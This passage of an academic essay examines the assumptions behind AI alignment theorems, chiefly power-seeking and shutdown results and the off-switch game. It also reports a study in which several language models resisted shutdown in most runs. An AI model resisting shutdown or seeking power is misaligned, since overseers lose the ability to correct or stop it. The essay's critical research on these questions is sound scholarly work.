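The proof uses only the probabilities p(A | θ) and p(B | θ), so it doesn't depend on how the agent makes its decision or how much of the state it sees. The result therefore doesn't require optimality, full observability, or even an MDP.

This lets Turner and Tadepalli treat a whole training process as the chooser. The developer's reward function is the parameter, and p gives the probability that training produces an agent that ends up in A or in B. In the simplest case, a program tries five actions many times, learns their rewards and settles on the one that seems best. They prove that, for any given action, at least four times as many reward functions lead the program to one of the other four actions as lead it to that one.

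Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They assign rewards to what appears on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more final screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, so under most reward functions, an agent that maximises the reward of the final screen leaves that room.

For a real learning algorithm, the argument also depends on what the algorithm can learn to do. Suppose the developer rewards the items the player holds at the end, and the first room contains only a key. An older algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave that room, so changing the rewards could not retarget it. A better algorithm might also learn to reach a sword a few rooms away. If its agent stays in the first room with the key, the key must carry more reward than the sword, and swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave. Turner and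 Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to retarget, and hence more prone to seek power.

They also give a case where the theorem supports opposite predictions. Suppose the player will die unless its first action is to climb down. If the reward function assigns values to the five possible actions, climbing down is best in only one fifth of the ways to assign five different values, so most reward functions lead to death. If it assigns values to the player's possible final locations, staying alive is best under most reward functions. The agent and the trap are the same in both cases, but the first permutes rewards over actions and the second permutes them over final locations. The choice of what to permute also decided the result when utility depended on full histories.

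The theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli say they do not yet see how to apply it to partially observable problems with infinitely many states.

### What remains after the weakening

Condition 2 is one of the two remaining assumptions about the parameters. It requires the set of possible parameters to contain enough permuted versions of its members. A designer might only ever write down the first, second and fifth utility functions in the table, two of which favour the ghost. The theorem doesn't apply to this set, because the other partners of the first two functions are missing. Turner has since called it unrealistic to assume that the set of utility functions people might specify is closed under permutation.

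Reading "most parameters" as "probably" adds the other assumption, because counting gives each member of an orbit the same weight. If the first two utility functions in the table each have a probability of 40 per cent and the other four have 5 per cent each, the maximiser dies 80 per cent of the time, even though four of the six functions favour fruit.

Turner and colleagues pointed this out in 2021. They say in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others, and they add in their discussion that we have relevant information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suggest that it may still be hard to find members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be right, but it is a claim about design, which their theorems don't cover.

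### Rewards that fit the training

For a trained system, one could hope to get the weights from the training itself. Krakovna and Kramar, who studied this problem, call a reward function training-compatible if everything the trained agent does in the states it visited during training is optimal for that function. Usually many functions qualify. For example, researchers trained an agent on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When they later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

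In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the agent faces the choice about shutdown in a new state, from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training. They argue that rewards in unvisited states don't affect the fit with training, so one can permute them freely. This would satisfy condition 2.

The permutation is the same swap that needed a high γ. It exchanges the reward a of shutdown, which counts only once, with the reward b of a recurrent state, which the agent can keep revisiting. If V is the expected discounted number of visits to that state, shutting down is optimal only if a is at least bV. After the swap, staying on is worth at least aV, which exceeds b when V is above 1. For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the agent reach the recurrent state in one step and stay there, so that V is 10. With a = 5 and b = 0.4, shutting down is worth 5 and staying on is worth 4. After the swap,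 shutting down is worth 0.4 and staying on is worth 50.

When γ is close enough to 1, all n reachable recurrent states can take part in a swap. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least n compatible functions then favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown, which gives the figure of n/(n + 1).

Condition 2 needs a closer look because unvisited states can affect the fit with training. Suppose a robot spent its whole training in a sorting hall and never used the door to the yard. In the yard, it can shut down or go to a parking bay and stay there. Let γ be 0.9, and let the rewards be 1 in the hall, 0 in the yard, 5 for shutdown and 0 in the bay. Staying in the hall forever is worth 10, while leaving and shutting down is worth 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, so staying is optimal and these rewards fit the training.

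If the rewards of shutdown and the bay are swapped, leaving for the bay is worth 1 + 0.81 × 50 = 41.5. A robot with these rewards would have used the door, so the swapped function does not fit the training. Only five of the 12 ways to distribute these four rewards over the four states fit. Shutting down in the yard is better under two of them, staying on is better under one, and the two options are equally good under the other two. The theorem would imply that staying on is better under at least as many of these functions as shutting down is.

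Ruling this out requires the further assumption that no action available during training leads to the unvisited states. CoinRun satisfies this assumption because an agent can't walk from one level into another. If a system could have reached the new situation during training but never did, that is some evidence about its goals, and freely permuting the rewards ignores it.

### Whether to count every reward function equally

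Even with this repair, n/(n + 1) is a share of reward functions. It becomes a probability only if we assume these reward functions are equally likely, an assumption Thorstad calls "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward". He notes that with infinitely many reward functions, we first have to define "equally likely", perhaps by limiting the rewards and rounding them.

Equal chances are in fact more than the conclusion needs, as one can see by applying the weakening test again. Suppose no function that favours shutdown is more than w times as likely as any of its n partners. Adding up the partners' probabilities gives

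P(stays on) ≥ (n/w) × P(shuts down).

Staying on is therefore more likely as long as w is below n. With three recurrent states, this holds even if functions that favour shutdown are nearly three times as likely as their partners. With 99, it holds even if they are nearly 99 times as likely. The dispute is then about whether training makes them more than n times as likely.

Thorstad argues that the result depends on assuming that every goal that fits past experience is equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children. Adding more bad options hardly lowers the chance that a decent person walks away, because that person has learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. But under the equal-likelihood assumption, the chance of walking away is at most one half,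 and it falls with each new option. Thorstad says that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

A person who walks away 95 per cent of the time despite 99 alternatives must have a w of at least 19 × 99 = 1,881. Any successful learner favours some ways of continuing its experience over others to a similar degree. If all ways of labelling new photographs were equally likely, a program that had learned to tell cats from dogs would be right about half the time, and real classifiers do far better. Krakovna and Kramar describe their new situation as a significant shift from training, but their formal definition counts a state as new if the agent never visited it, however much it resembles one that the agent did visit.

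Experiments on language models also suggest that the number of options matters less than the details of the situation. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then announced that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A more emphatic instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. The options and training were the same each time, so counting the reward functions that fit the training could not have predicted these differences.

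Turner came to a similar view of Krakovna and Kramar's assumption. He objected that it already describes some trained networks poorly, such as a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still tended to head for that corner. If the mouse had learned to seek a random square of a 25-by-25 maze, that square would be in the corner block only 4 per cent of the time. Turner had predicted the mouse's behaviour from a different idea, that training strengthens whatever regularly accompanied reward.

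Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions and ask for further work on how likely these are to hold. Krakovna replied to Turner that her claim was narrower than he supposed. She argued that the set of compatible goals can predict a tendency to seek power, even though it may not predict what an agent does in general. She also expected that an agent pursuing things that had been correlated with reward would often find power useful. This is plausible, but it relies on a claim about which goals training produces instead of a count of compatible goals. Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and still thought power-seeking reasonably likely for other reasons.

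Thorstad's objection to the figure n/(n + 1) is convincing, but it doesn't establish that trained systems will accept shutdown. He grants that present training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, in which case the learned features might guide a system poorly when it receives one. We would then need evidence about that particular system to know how it generalises.

### What the usual checklist would have found

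A reviewer who tested only the assumptions about Markov structure, observability, discounting and the horizon would have found plenty to report about these theorems. The table shows which assumptions each result about shutdown or survival needs.

| | Turner and colleagues | Turner and Tadepalli | Krakovna and Kramar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov dynamics | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full observability | Yes | No | Yes |
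| Discounting | Average reward | No restriction | γ close to 1 |
| Horizon | Infinite | No restriction | Infinite |
| Optimal choice | Yes | No | Yes, for the learned reward |
| Equal weights, to read "most" as "probably" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem makes none of the usual four assumptions, so it would have passed the whole checklist. But the claim about real systems depends most on the last row, which is the same in all three columns, so a reviewer using the checklist might well have thought the claim better supported than it was. Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model. The agreement among these three results is no evidence for equal weights, because none of them varies the weights.

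Of the four usual tests, only the one for Markov reward came close to exposing the assumption that every reward function has equal weight. Letting reward depend on the full history changed the set of functions to count, and there was no longer a majority for staying on. But that test still gave every function in the new set the same weight. The assumption is easier to find from the wording of the conclusion. "Most", "tend to" and "likely" all require a way of weighting cases, and a reviewer can add that weighting to the list of assumptions even if the proof never mentions it.

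## What these tests can miss, and how to reach a verdict

A result can pass every test because all the compared models share the same mistake, such as the equal weights in the power-seeking theorems. Philosophers have argued for decades about this and other weaknesses of robustness analysis, mostly with examples from ecology and economics. Their objections also apply to alignment proofs, and some change how a reviewer should test an assumption or interpret the result.

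### Models that share a false assumption

*Buyer beware* (Odenbaugh and Alexandrova 2011) argues that robustness analysis helps discover hypotheses but does little to confirm them, because replacing one false assumption leaves the others in place. One of its examples is Horn's model of how tree species succeed one another in a forest. Horn showed that his result did not depend on the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces a dead one, but he did not do the same for the model's other false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova say that removing doubt about such a result would require an "absolute" robustness analysis, which finds a true replacement for every questionable assumption.

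Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that no model could meet this standard, because every model contains some idealisation. By the same logic, a model that gets the gravitational constant wrong by 0.3 per cent would not represent gravity at all. But they concede that robustness analysis cannot replace data, that it raises confidence only if the substantive assumptions are already fairly realistic, and that the gain is a matter of degree. They also agree that a single check like Horn's is not enough to make a theorem credible.

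The two sides also disagree about whether the compared models are independent. Kuorikoski and colleagues say that only the false parts of the models' assumptions need to be independent. For example, some models of where industry settles use iceberg transport costs, which treat part of the shipment as melting away in transit, and others use linear costs. Both assume, realistically, that costs rise with distance. The false parts are the melting and the straight line, and there is no prior reason to expect them to affect the result in the same way.

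The off-switch game shows a limit of this reply. A constant error rate and the curve π(U) misdescribe human error in different ways, and with either one, waiting stays best in the flight example until the traveller errs in about a third of cases. But both calculations also assume that the AI knows how often the traveller errs. Suppose the traveller errs 5 per cent of the time and the AI believes it is 40 per cent. The AI values waiting at 2 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it acts at once, and the traveller gets 1 on average instead of 1.85. Trying more error curves would never have revealed this problem. After a result passes a test, a reviewer should therefore list the assumptions that the compared models still share and check whether they are true.

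Agreement among many models doesn't help if none of them resembles the real system. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, explain this with a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. If a result holds however far the model's residents can see, it is true of a real city only if one of those versions of the model describes that city correctly. Similarly, one could try a hundred values of γ between 0.7 and 0.99 in the infinite-horizon conveyor belt model, and the agent would never stop the belt. If the real belt runs for a known number of steps, all hundred models are wrong about the last step.

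Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also suspect that modellers pick alternative assumptions under which a favoured theorem survives. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not know whether this bias exists, but they would bet against it, because rival modellers have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. In alignment, whether rivals have tested a result depends on the theorem. Several later papers looked for ways to break the off-switch result, but a new theorem may have been checked only by its authors. A reviewer can reduce the bias by choosing the alternatives before anyone knows whether the result survives them.

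### When one exchange changes the whole model

Modellers often choose a tractability assumption because it fits the rest of the mathematics, so a substitute may not fit. Lisciandra raised this problem for economics in 2017. *Model robustness in economics* (O'Loughlin and Li, 2022) describes her argument that replacing such an assumption can change the main mathematical structure, in which case the modeller is no longer evaluating the same model under different assumptions. In Krugman's model, for instance, iceberg costs also remove the need to model a separate transport industry. Such connections may be why Ottaviano and co-workers replaced the transport costs and the utility function together.

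Alignment proofs have the same problem. Replacing discounting with average reward still keeps endless totals finite, but it also removes the effect of any finite delay. Turner and colleagues' theorem about shutdown relies on such delays having no effect. Putting the history into the state similarly changes which reward functions a theorem counts. If a conclusion changes after a substitution like these, the reviewer has to find out whether the intended change or its side effect was responsible.

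O'Loughlin and Li reply that the aim is to keep a component of the model and vary only its mathematical formulation. The mathematical properties can change, provided that the formula still represents the same thing. Before replacing a formula, reviewers can therefore ask whether the new one represents the same thing as the old. For example, if γ represents impatience, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t)² is another way to formulate it. Switching to average reward would remove that component, because an agent that maximises average reward has no impatience.

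They also propose two remedies for cases where an exchange is difficult, namely error analysis and independent empirical support. One form of error analysis is to calculate the largest mistake that the false assumption could cause and compare it with the margin by which the conclusion holds. Take a belt with a stop request pending, γ = 0.9 and n steps left. The infinite-horizon model wrongly includes reward from after the end of the run, which is worth

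0.9ⁿ/(1 − 0.9) = 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

In that model, carrying on beats stopping by 10 − 3 = 7. The error is about 6.6 at four steps and smaller for longer runs, so the agent carries on whenever at least four steps remain. This bound is conservative, since the agent in fact carries on until the last step, but it didn't require solving the finite model.

### When some falsehoods are better than others

Harris (2021), another critic of robustness analysis, doubts that all false models are equally adequate. Fuller quotes Harris's remark that one formula for the predators' catch in the predator–prey equations may be more adequate than another, even though both are strictly false. If so, the implications of the most adequate model matter more than whether the models agree.

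In the flight example, the error rate at which waiting stops being best depended on whether the traveller tends to stop good changes or approve bad ones. There is no point in counting how many models favour waiting. A developer who has watched supervisors approve almost everything should start from the model in which the only mistake is approving bad changes, though no supervisor fits it exactly.

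Fuller concludes that tractability assumptions raise different problems, because only some of them have a known best replacement. Ecologists often treat population size as continuous because differential equations are convenient, but animals come in whole numbers, so the better assumption is known. For other assumptions, several options are equally acceptable and none is best. He would sort assumptions by this difference, because it determines whether to correct an assumption or try a range of alternatives. Knowing that an author introduced an assumption for convenience is not enough to decide which to do.

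Sensitivity to a value is harmless if the value is known and stable, as with the gravitational constant. Fuller takes this condition from Woodward (2006). Woodward's contrasting example was economists' models of social preferences, which describe how much people care about what others receive. These models succeed only for particular values of a few parameters. No evidence favours those values over others, and they probably vary between people and situations.

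Even an accurately measured value can mislead a reviewer if it varies from case to case. Suppose a supervisor of the flight-booking AI errs in 5 per cent of cases when rested and 45 per cent when tired, and is tired half the time. The average is 25 per cent, at which waiting is worth 1.25 and acting is worth 1, so a reviewer who knows only the average will expect the AI to wait. But if the AI can tell when the supervisor is tired, waiting is worth only 2 − 3 × 0.45 = 0.65 to it at those times, so it will act without asking in half of all cases.

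### When the parts of a model have no separate effects

Robustness analysis tries to find out which parts of a model produce its result. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, argues that this takes three things for granted:

- The features of the real system that matter can be isolated from those that do not.
- The accurate parts of the model can be isolated from the inaccurate ones.
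- The accurate parts correspond to the features that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only the others.

Rice thinks that many of the best scientific models fail these conditions because their idealisations interact and distort nearly everything. He accepts decomposition where it works, but thinks a model that can't be decomposed can still explain something if changing one quantity affects another in the model much as it does in reality, even if the reasons are quite different.

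A proof makes the second condition easier to examine because a reviewer can see which line uses which assumption. But this doesn't show how much each assumption contributes. In the flight example, waiting beats acting by 1, which requires both an AI that is unsure what the traveller wants and a traveller whose answer is informative. If either is missing, there is no gain, so there is no sensible way to divide the 1 between them.

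Smaller changes interact too. The effect of human error, for example, depends on how confident the AI is that the traveller wants the earlier flight. If the AI assigns this a probability of q, an error rate of ε reduces the gain from waiting by 2ε(1 + q). At ε = 0.1, the reduction is 0.3 when q = 0.5 and 0.38 when q = 0.9.

A reviewer seldom needs to divide the credit, because applying the theorem only requires knowing which combinations of values make its conclusion true. Rice's alternative also suggests raising the supervisor's error rate to see whether a real AI system asks less often, as the model predicts.

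### Relaxing assumptions together

Critics cited in *How narratives can deidealize models* argue that the way modellers construct models usually prevents them from relaxing assumptions one by one. Even when they can, testing each assumption separately can give the wrong answer.

In the flight example, two changes can together reverse the AI's choice even though neither does so alone. If getting the traveller's answer lowers the payoff by 0.6, waiting is worth 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If getting the answer doesn't lower the payoff but the traveller errs 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 2 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. Acting is worth 1, so waiting is better in both cases. With both changes, waiting is worth 2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.8, so the AI acts without asking.

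More generally, waiting is best as long as 3ε + c is below 1, where ε is the error rate and c is the cost of an answer. The single tests allow any cost up to 1 and any error rate up to one third, but waiting is not best for half of the combinations in that range.

Testing pairs isn't always enough either. With the AI's confidence q included, the gain from waiting is

2(1 − q) − 2ε(1 + q) − c.

The table starts from q = 0.5, ε = 0 and c = 0 and changes them to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3.

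| What changes | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Confidence | 0.60 |
| Error | 0.70 |
| Cost | 0.70 |
| Confidence and error | 0.26 |
| Confidence and cost | 0.30 |
| Error and cost | 0.40 |
| All three | −0.04 |

Ten assumptions have 1,023 such combinations, but a reviewer rarely has to try them all. More confidence, more error and a higher cost each reduce the gain, so the reviewer only needs to test all three at their worst plausible values together. If waiting is still best at those values, it is best for every milder combination. If not, the reviewer can restore the assumptions one at a time to see which ones make waiting best again. In this example, restoring any one of the three is enough.

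Some violations offset each other instead. If getting the human's answer lowers the value of waiting to 0.8, a drop of 1.2, the AI acts, because acting is worth 1. But the original game also assumes that bypassing the human carries no penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, acting is worth only 0.5, and waiting is best again. Testing one assumption at a time can therefore also make a theorem look weaker than it is.

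The hardest case to notice is when either of two assumptions is enough for the conclusion. In the file-deletion game, always waiting is optimal when the human sees both the version and the code type and the AI sees neither. It remains optimal if only the human's view changes, so that the human no longer sees the code type, or if only the AI's view changes, so that the AI does see it. With both changes, always waiting is no longer optimal, because it yields 1 while the best policy pair yields 7/4.

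Neither change had any effect alone, so a reviewer who added up the separate losses would have predicted no loss from making both. This is because the conclusion needs only that the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and either assumption guarantees that. Reviewers should therefore test assumptions together if they support the same step of the proof.

### The decision rule

After these tests, an author or reviewer can ask up to three questions about each assumption or group of assumptions.

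1. Does the conclusion depend on it?
2. If so, is it true of the systems in the target claim, made true by design, or false?
3. If it is false, does the conclusion fail gradually or at once?

| Answer | What it warrants |
|---|---|
| The conclusion does not depend on it | Accept, and drop or weaken the assumption |
| Nobody knows whether the conclusion depends on it | Ask for a counterexample or an extension |
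| It depends, and the assumption is true | Accept, and cite the evidence |
| It depends, and designers can make the assumption true | Narrow the claim to systems with that design |
| It depends, the assumption is false, and the conclusion fails gradually | Narrow the claim to a stated range |
| It depends, the assumption is false, and the conclusion fails at once | Reject the reading |

For the first question, the test must be one the conclusion could fail. Houkes and colleagues describe Schupbach's (2018) proposal that robustness analysis helps by ruling out rival explanations of a result. Someone might suspect that the AI in the flight example waits only because asking is free. If that were right, the AI should stop waiting when the cost is set to 0.6, but it doesn't. Varying γ would test nothing, because the game has only one round.

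The second question is about the systems in the target claim, so the same theorem can get different verdicts for different claims. For example, the assumption that a system runs in a sealed room is true of one that someone has built that way and inspected, but false of a chatbot on the open internet. If nobody knows whether an assumption is true, the author should make the claim conditional on it and say what evidence would settle it.

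Whether a conclusion fails gradually often depends on its wording. "Waiting is never worse, whatever the AI believes" is false if getting an answer lowers the payoff at all, whereas "Waiting is best in the flight example" is false only if it lowers the payoff by more than 1. Narrowing a claim often means replacing "always" or "never" with a range, such as any reduction up to 1.

Some assumptions that look all-or-nothing can be varied by degree. In the file-deletion game, suppose the AI has only a signal of the code type, which is right with probability a. After a signal of "legacy", running the code is worth a on average, and waiting is worth 2.5 − 3a. Waiting is better until a reaches 0.625. So in this game an AI can have some private information and still always wait. The original comparison would have missed this because it considered only seeing the code and not seeing it.

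Other conclusions do fail at once, such as the claim that the belt agent never stops. This is false for every finite run of known length, however long, so a reviewer should reject it. The author could instead claim that the agent does not stop before the last step, which is true at γ = 0.9.

Rejecting a reading means concluding that the theorem does not support the target claim. The theorem is still true and may be useful. Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that scientists often use theorems with false assumptions as baselines. One theorem in economics shows that markets are efficient under certain conditions, including complete information and no pollution or other side effects on third parties. Economists who know that these conditions fail use the theorem to explain why real markets are inefficient. Researchers can use the off-switch theorem the same way, because if an AI values waiting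 less than acting immediately, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false.

Applied to theorems from the earlier tests, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Theorem | Assumption | Answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | The AI's beliefs about U are correct | No dependence | Accept the claim about which move the AI prefers |
| Off-switch | Answers are free and correct | Dependence, false, gradual failure | Narrow to a range of costs, errors and confidence |
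| Reward shaping | Infinite horizon | Dependence, false for training in episodes, gradual failure if γ is below 1 | Narrow to long episodes, or set the final potential to zero |
| Unambitious agent | Sealed room and a single episode | Dependence, true by design | Narrow to systems that someone has inspected |
| Safe interruption of Q-learning | The state records whatever interruptions change | Dependence, true of some systems | Ask what the state leaves out |
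| Power-seeking, with "most" read as "probably" | Equal weights | Dependence, unsupported, gradual failure | Reject "probably" until evidence limits how unequal the weights are |

To apply the rule to a complete claim, suppose someone cites the off-switch theorem as support for "an assistant that is unsure what its user wants will ask before acting". The claim is about a flight-booking assistant with the payoffs used above. Its developer finds that getting an answer lowers the payoff by 0.3, that the user errs 10 per cent of the time, and that the assistant is typically 70 per cent confident. The gain from waiting is then −0.04, so the claim is false of this assistant, even though it is unsure what its user wants.

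If a shorter question reduces the cost to 0.2, the gain becomes 0.06 and the claim is true. But an error rate of 12 per cent instead of 10 would make it false again. A reviewer should accept the claim only if it is stated together with the inequality, and should ask how accurately the developer measured the error rate. The assistant's estimates of these quantities matter too, since it may act on a mistaken one.

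### When no alternative derivation is feasible

Sometimes nobody can redo the proof without the assumption. Houkes and colleagues note that changing a model may leave it with no tractable results, so the effect of the change cannot be determined. A reviewer can still ask for other evidence.

The easiest check is often to search small models for a counterexample. A computer can find the optimal policy for every arrangement of rewards in a model with a few states, and one failure proves that the general theorem needs the assumption. The conveyor belt has three states, and the shortest corridor in which the average-reward result failed had only fifteen, so small models can be informative. Finding no counterexample is much weaker evidence, particularly if the target claim is about large systems.

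Researchers can also simulate the mechanism in a different kind of model. According to the Volterra principle, a poison that harms both predators and prey increases the relative number of prey. Ecologists first derived this principle from equations for whole populations, and Weisberg and Reisman later obtained it by simulating individual animals. Kuorikoski and colleagues consider such agreement valuable because the two kinds of model need entirely different tractability assumptions. But Houkes and colleagues argue that researchers may use the known principle to decide which simulation to keep, and a simulation chosen because it reproduces a result is not independent evidence for that result.

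They think changing the framework may be most useful when it fails to reproduce a result. Borg and co-workers, for example, modelled scientists as exchanging arguments and could not reproduce some earlier results on how communication among scientists affects their research. The failure helped them identify which assumptions were responsible and specify where the earlier results apply. A reviewer who receives a simulation that contradicts a theorem should ask which difference between the two models explains the contradiction before rejecting either.

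Many economists and ecologists, as Kuorikoski and colleagues note, often have only observational data, but an AI developer can run the same system thousands of times and change a single condition, such as the penalty for asking a question or what the supervisor sees. If the target claim is about an existing system, such a test may be more useful than another derivation. If the system does not exist yet, experiments on current systems support the claim only if there is reason to think the relevant behaviour will carry over.

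If none of this is possible, the claim should include the assumption, in the abstract as well as in the theorem. For example, an author can write "if the supervisor knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI will not bypass the supervisor". A reviewer should ask for that wording and not record the assumption as harmless just because nobody has managed to test it. If someone later finds a proof that doesn't need the assumption, they can remove it from the claim.
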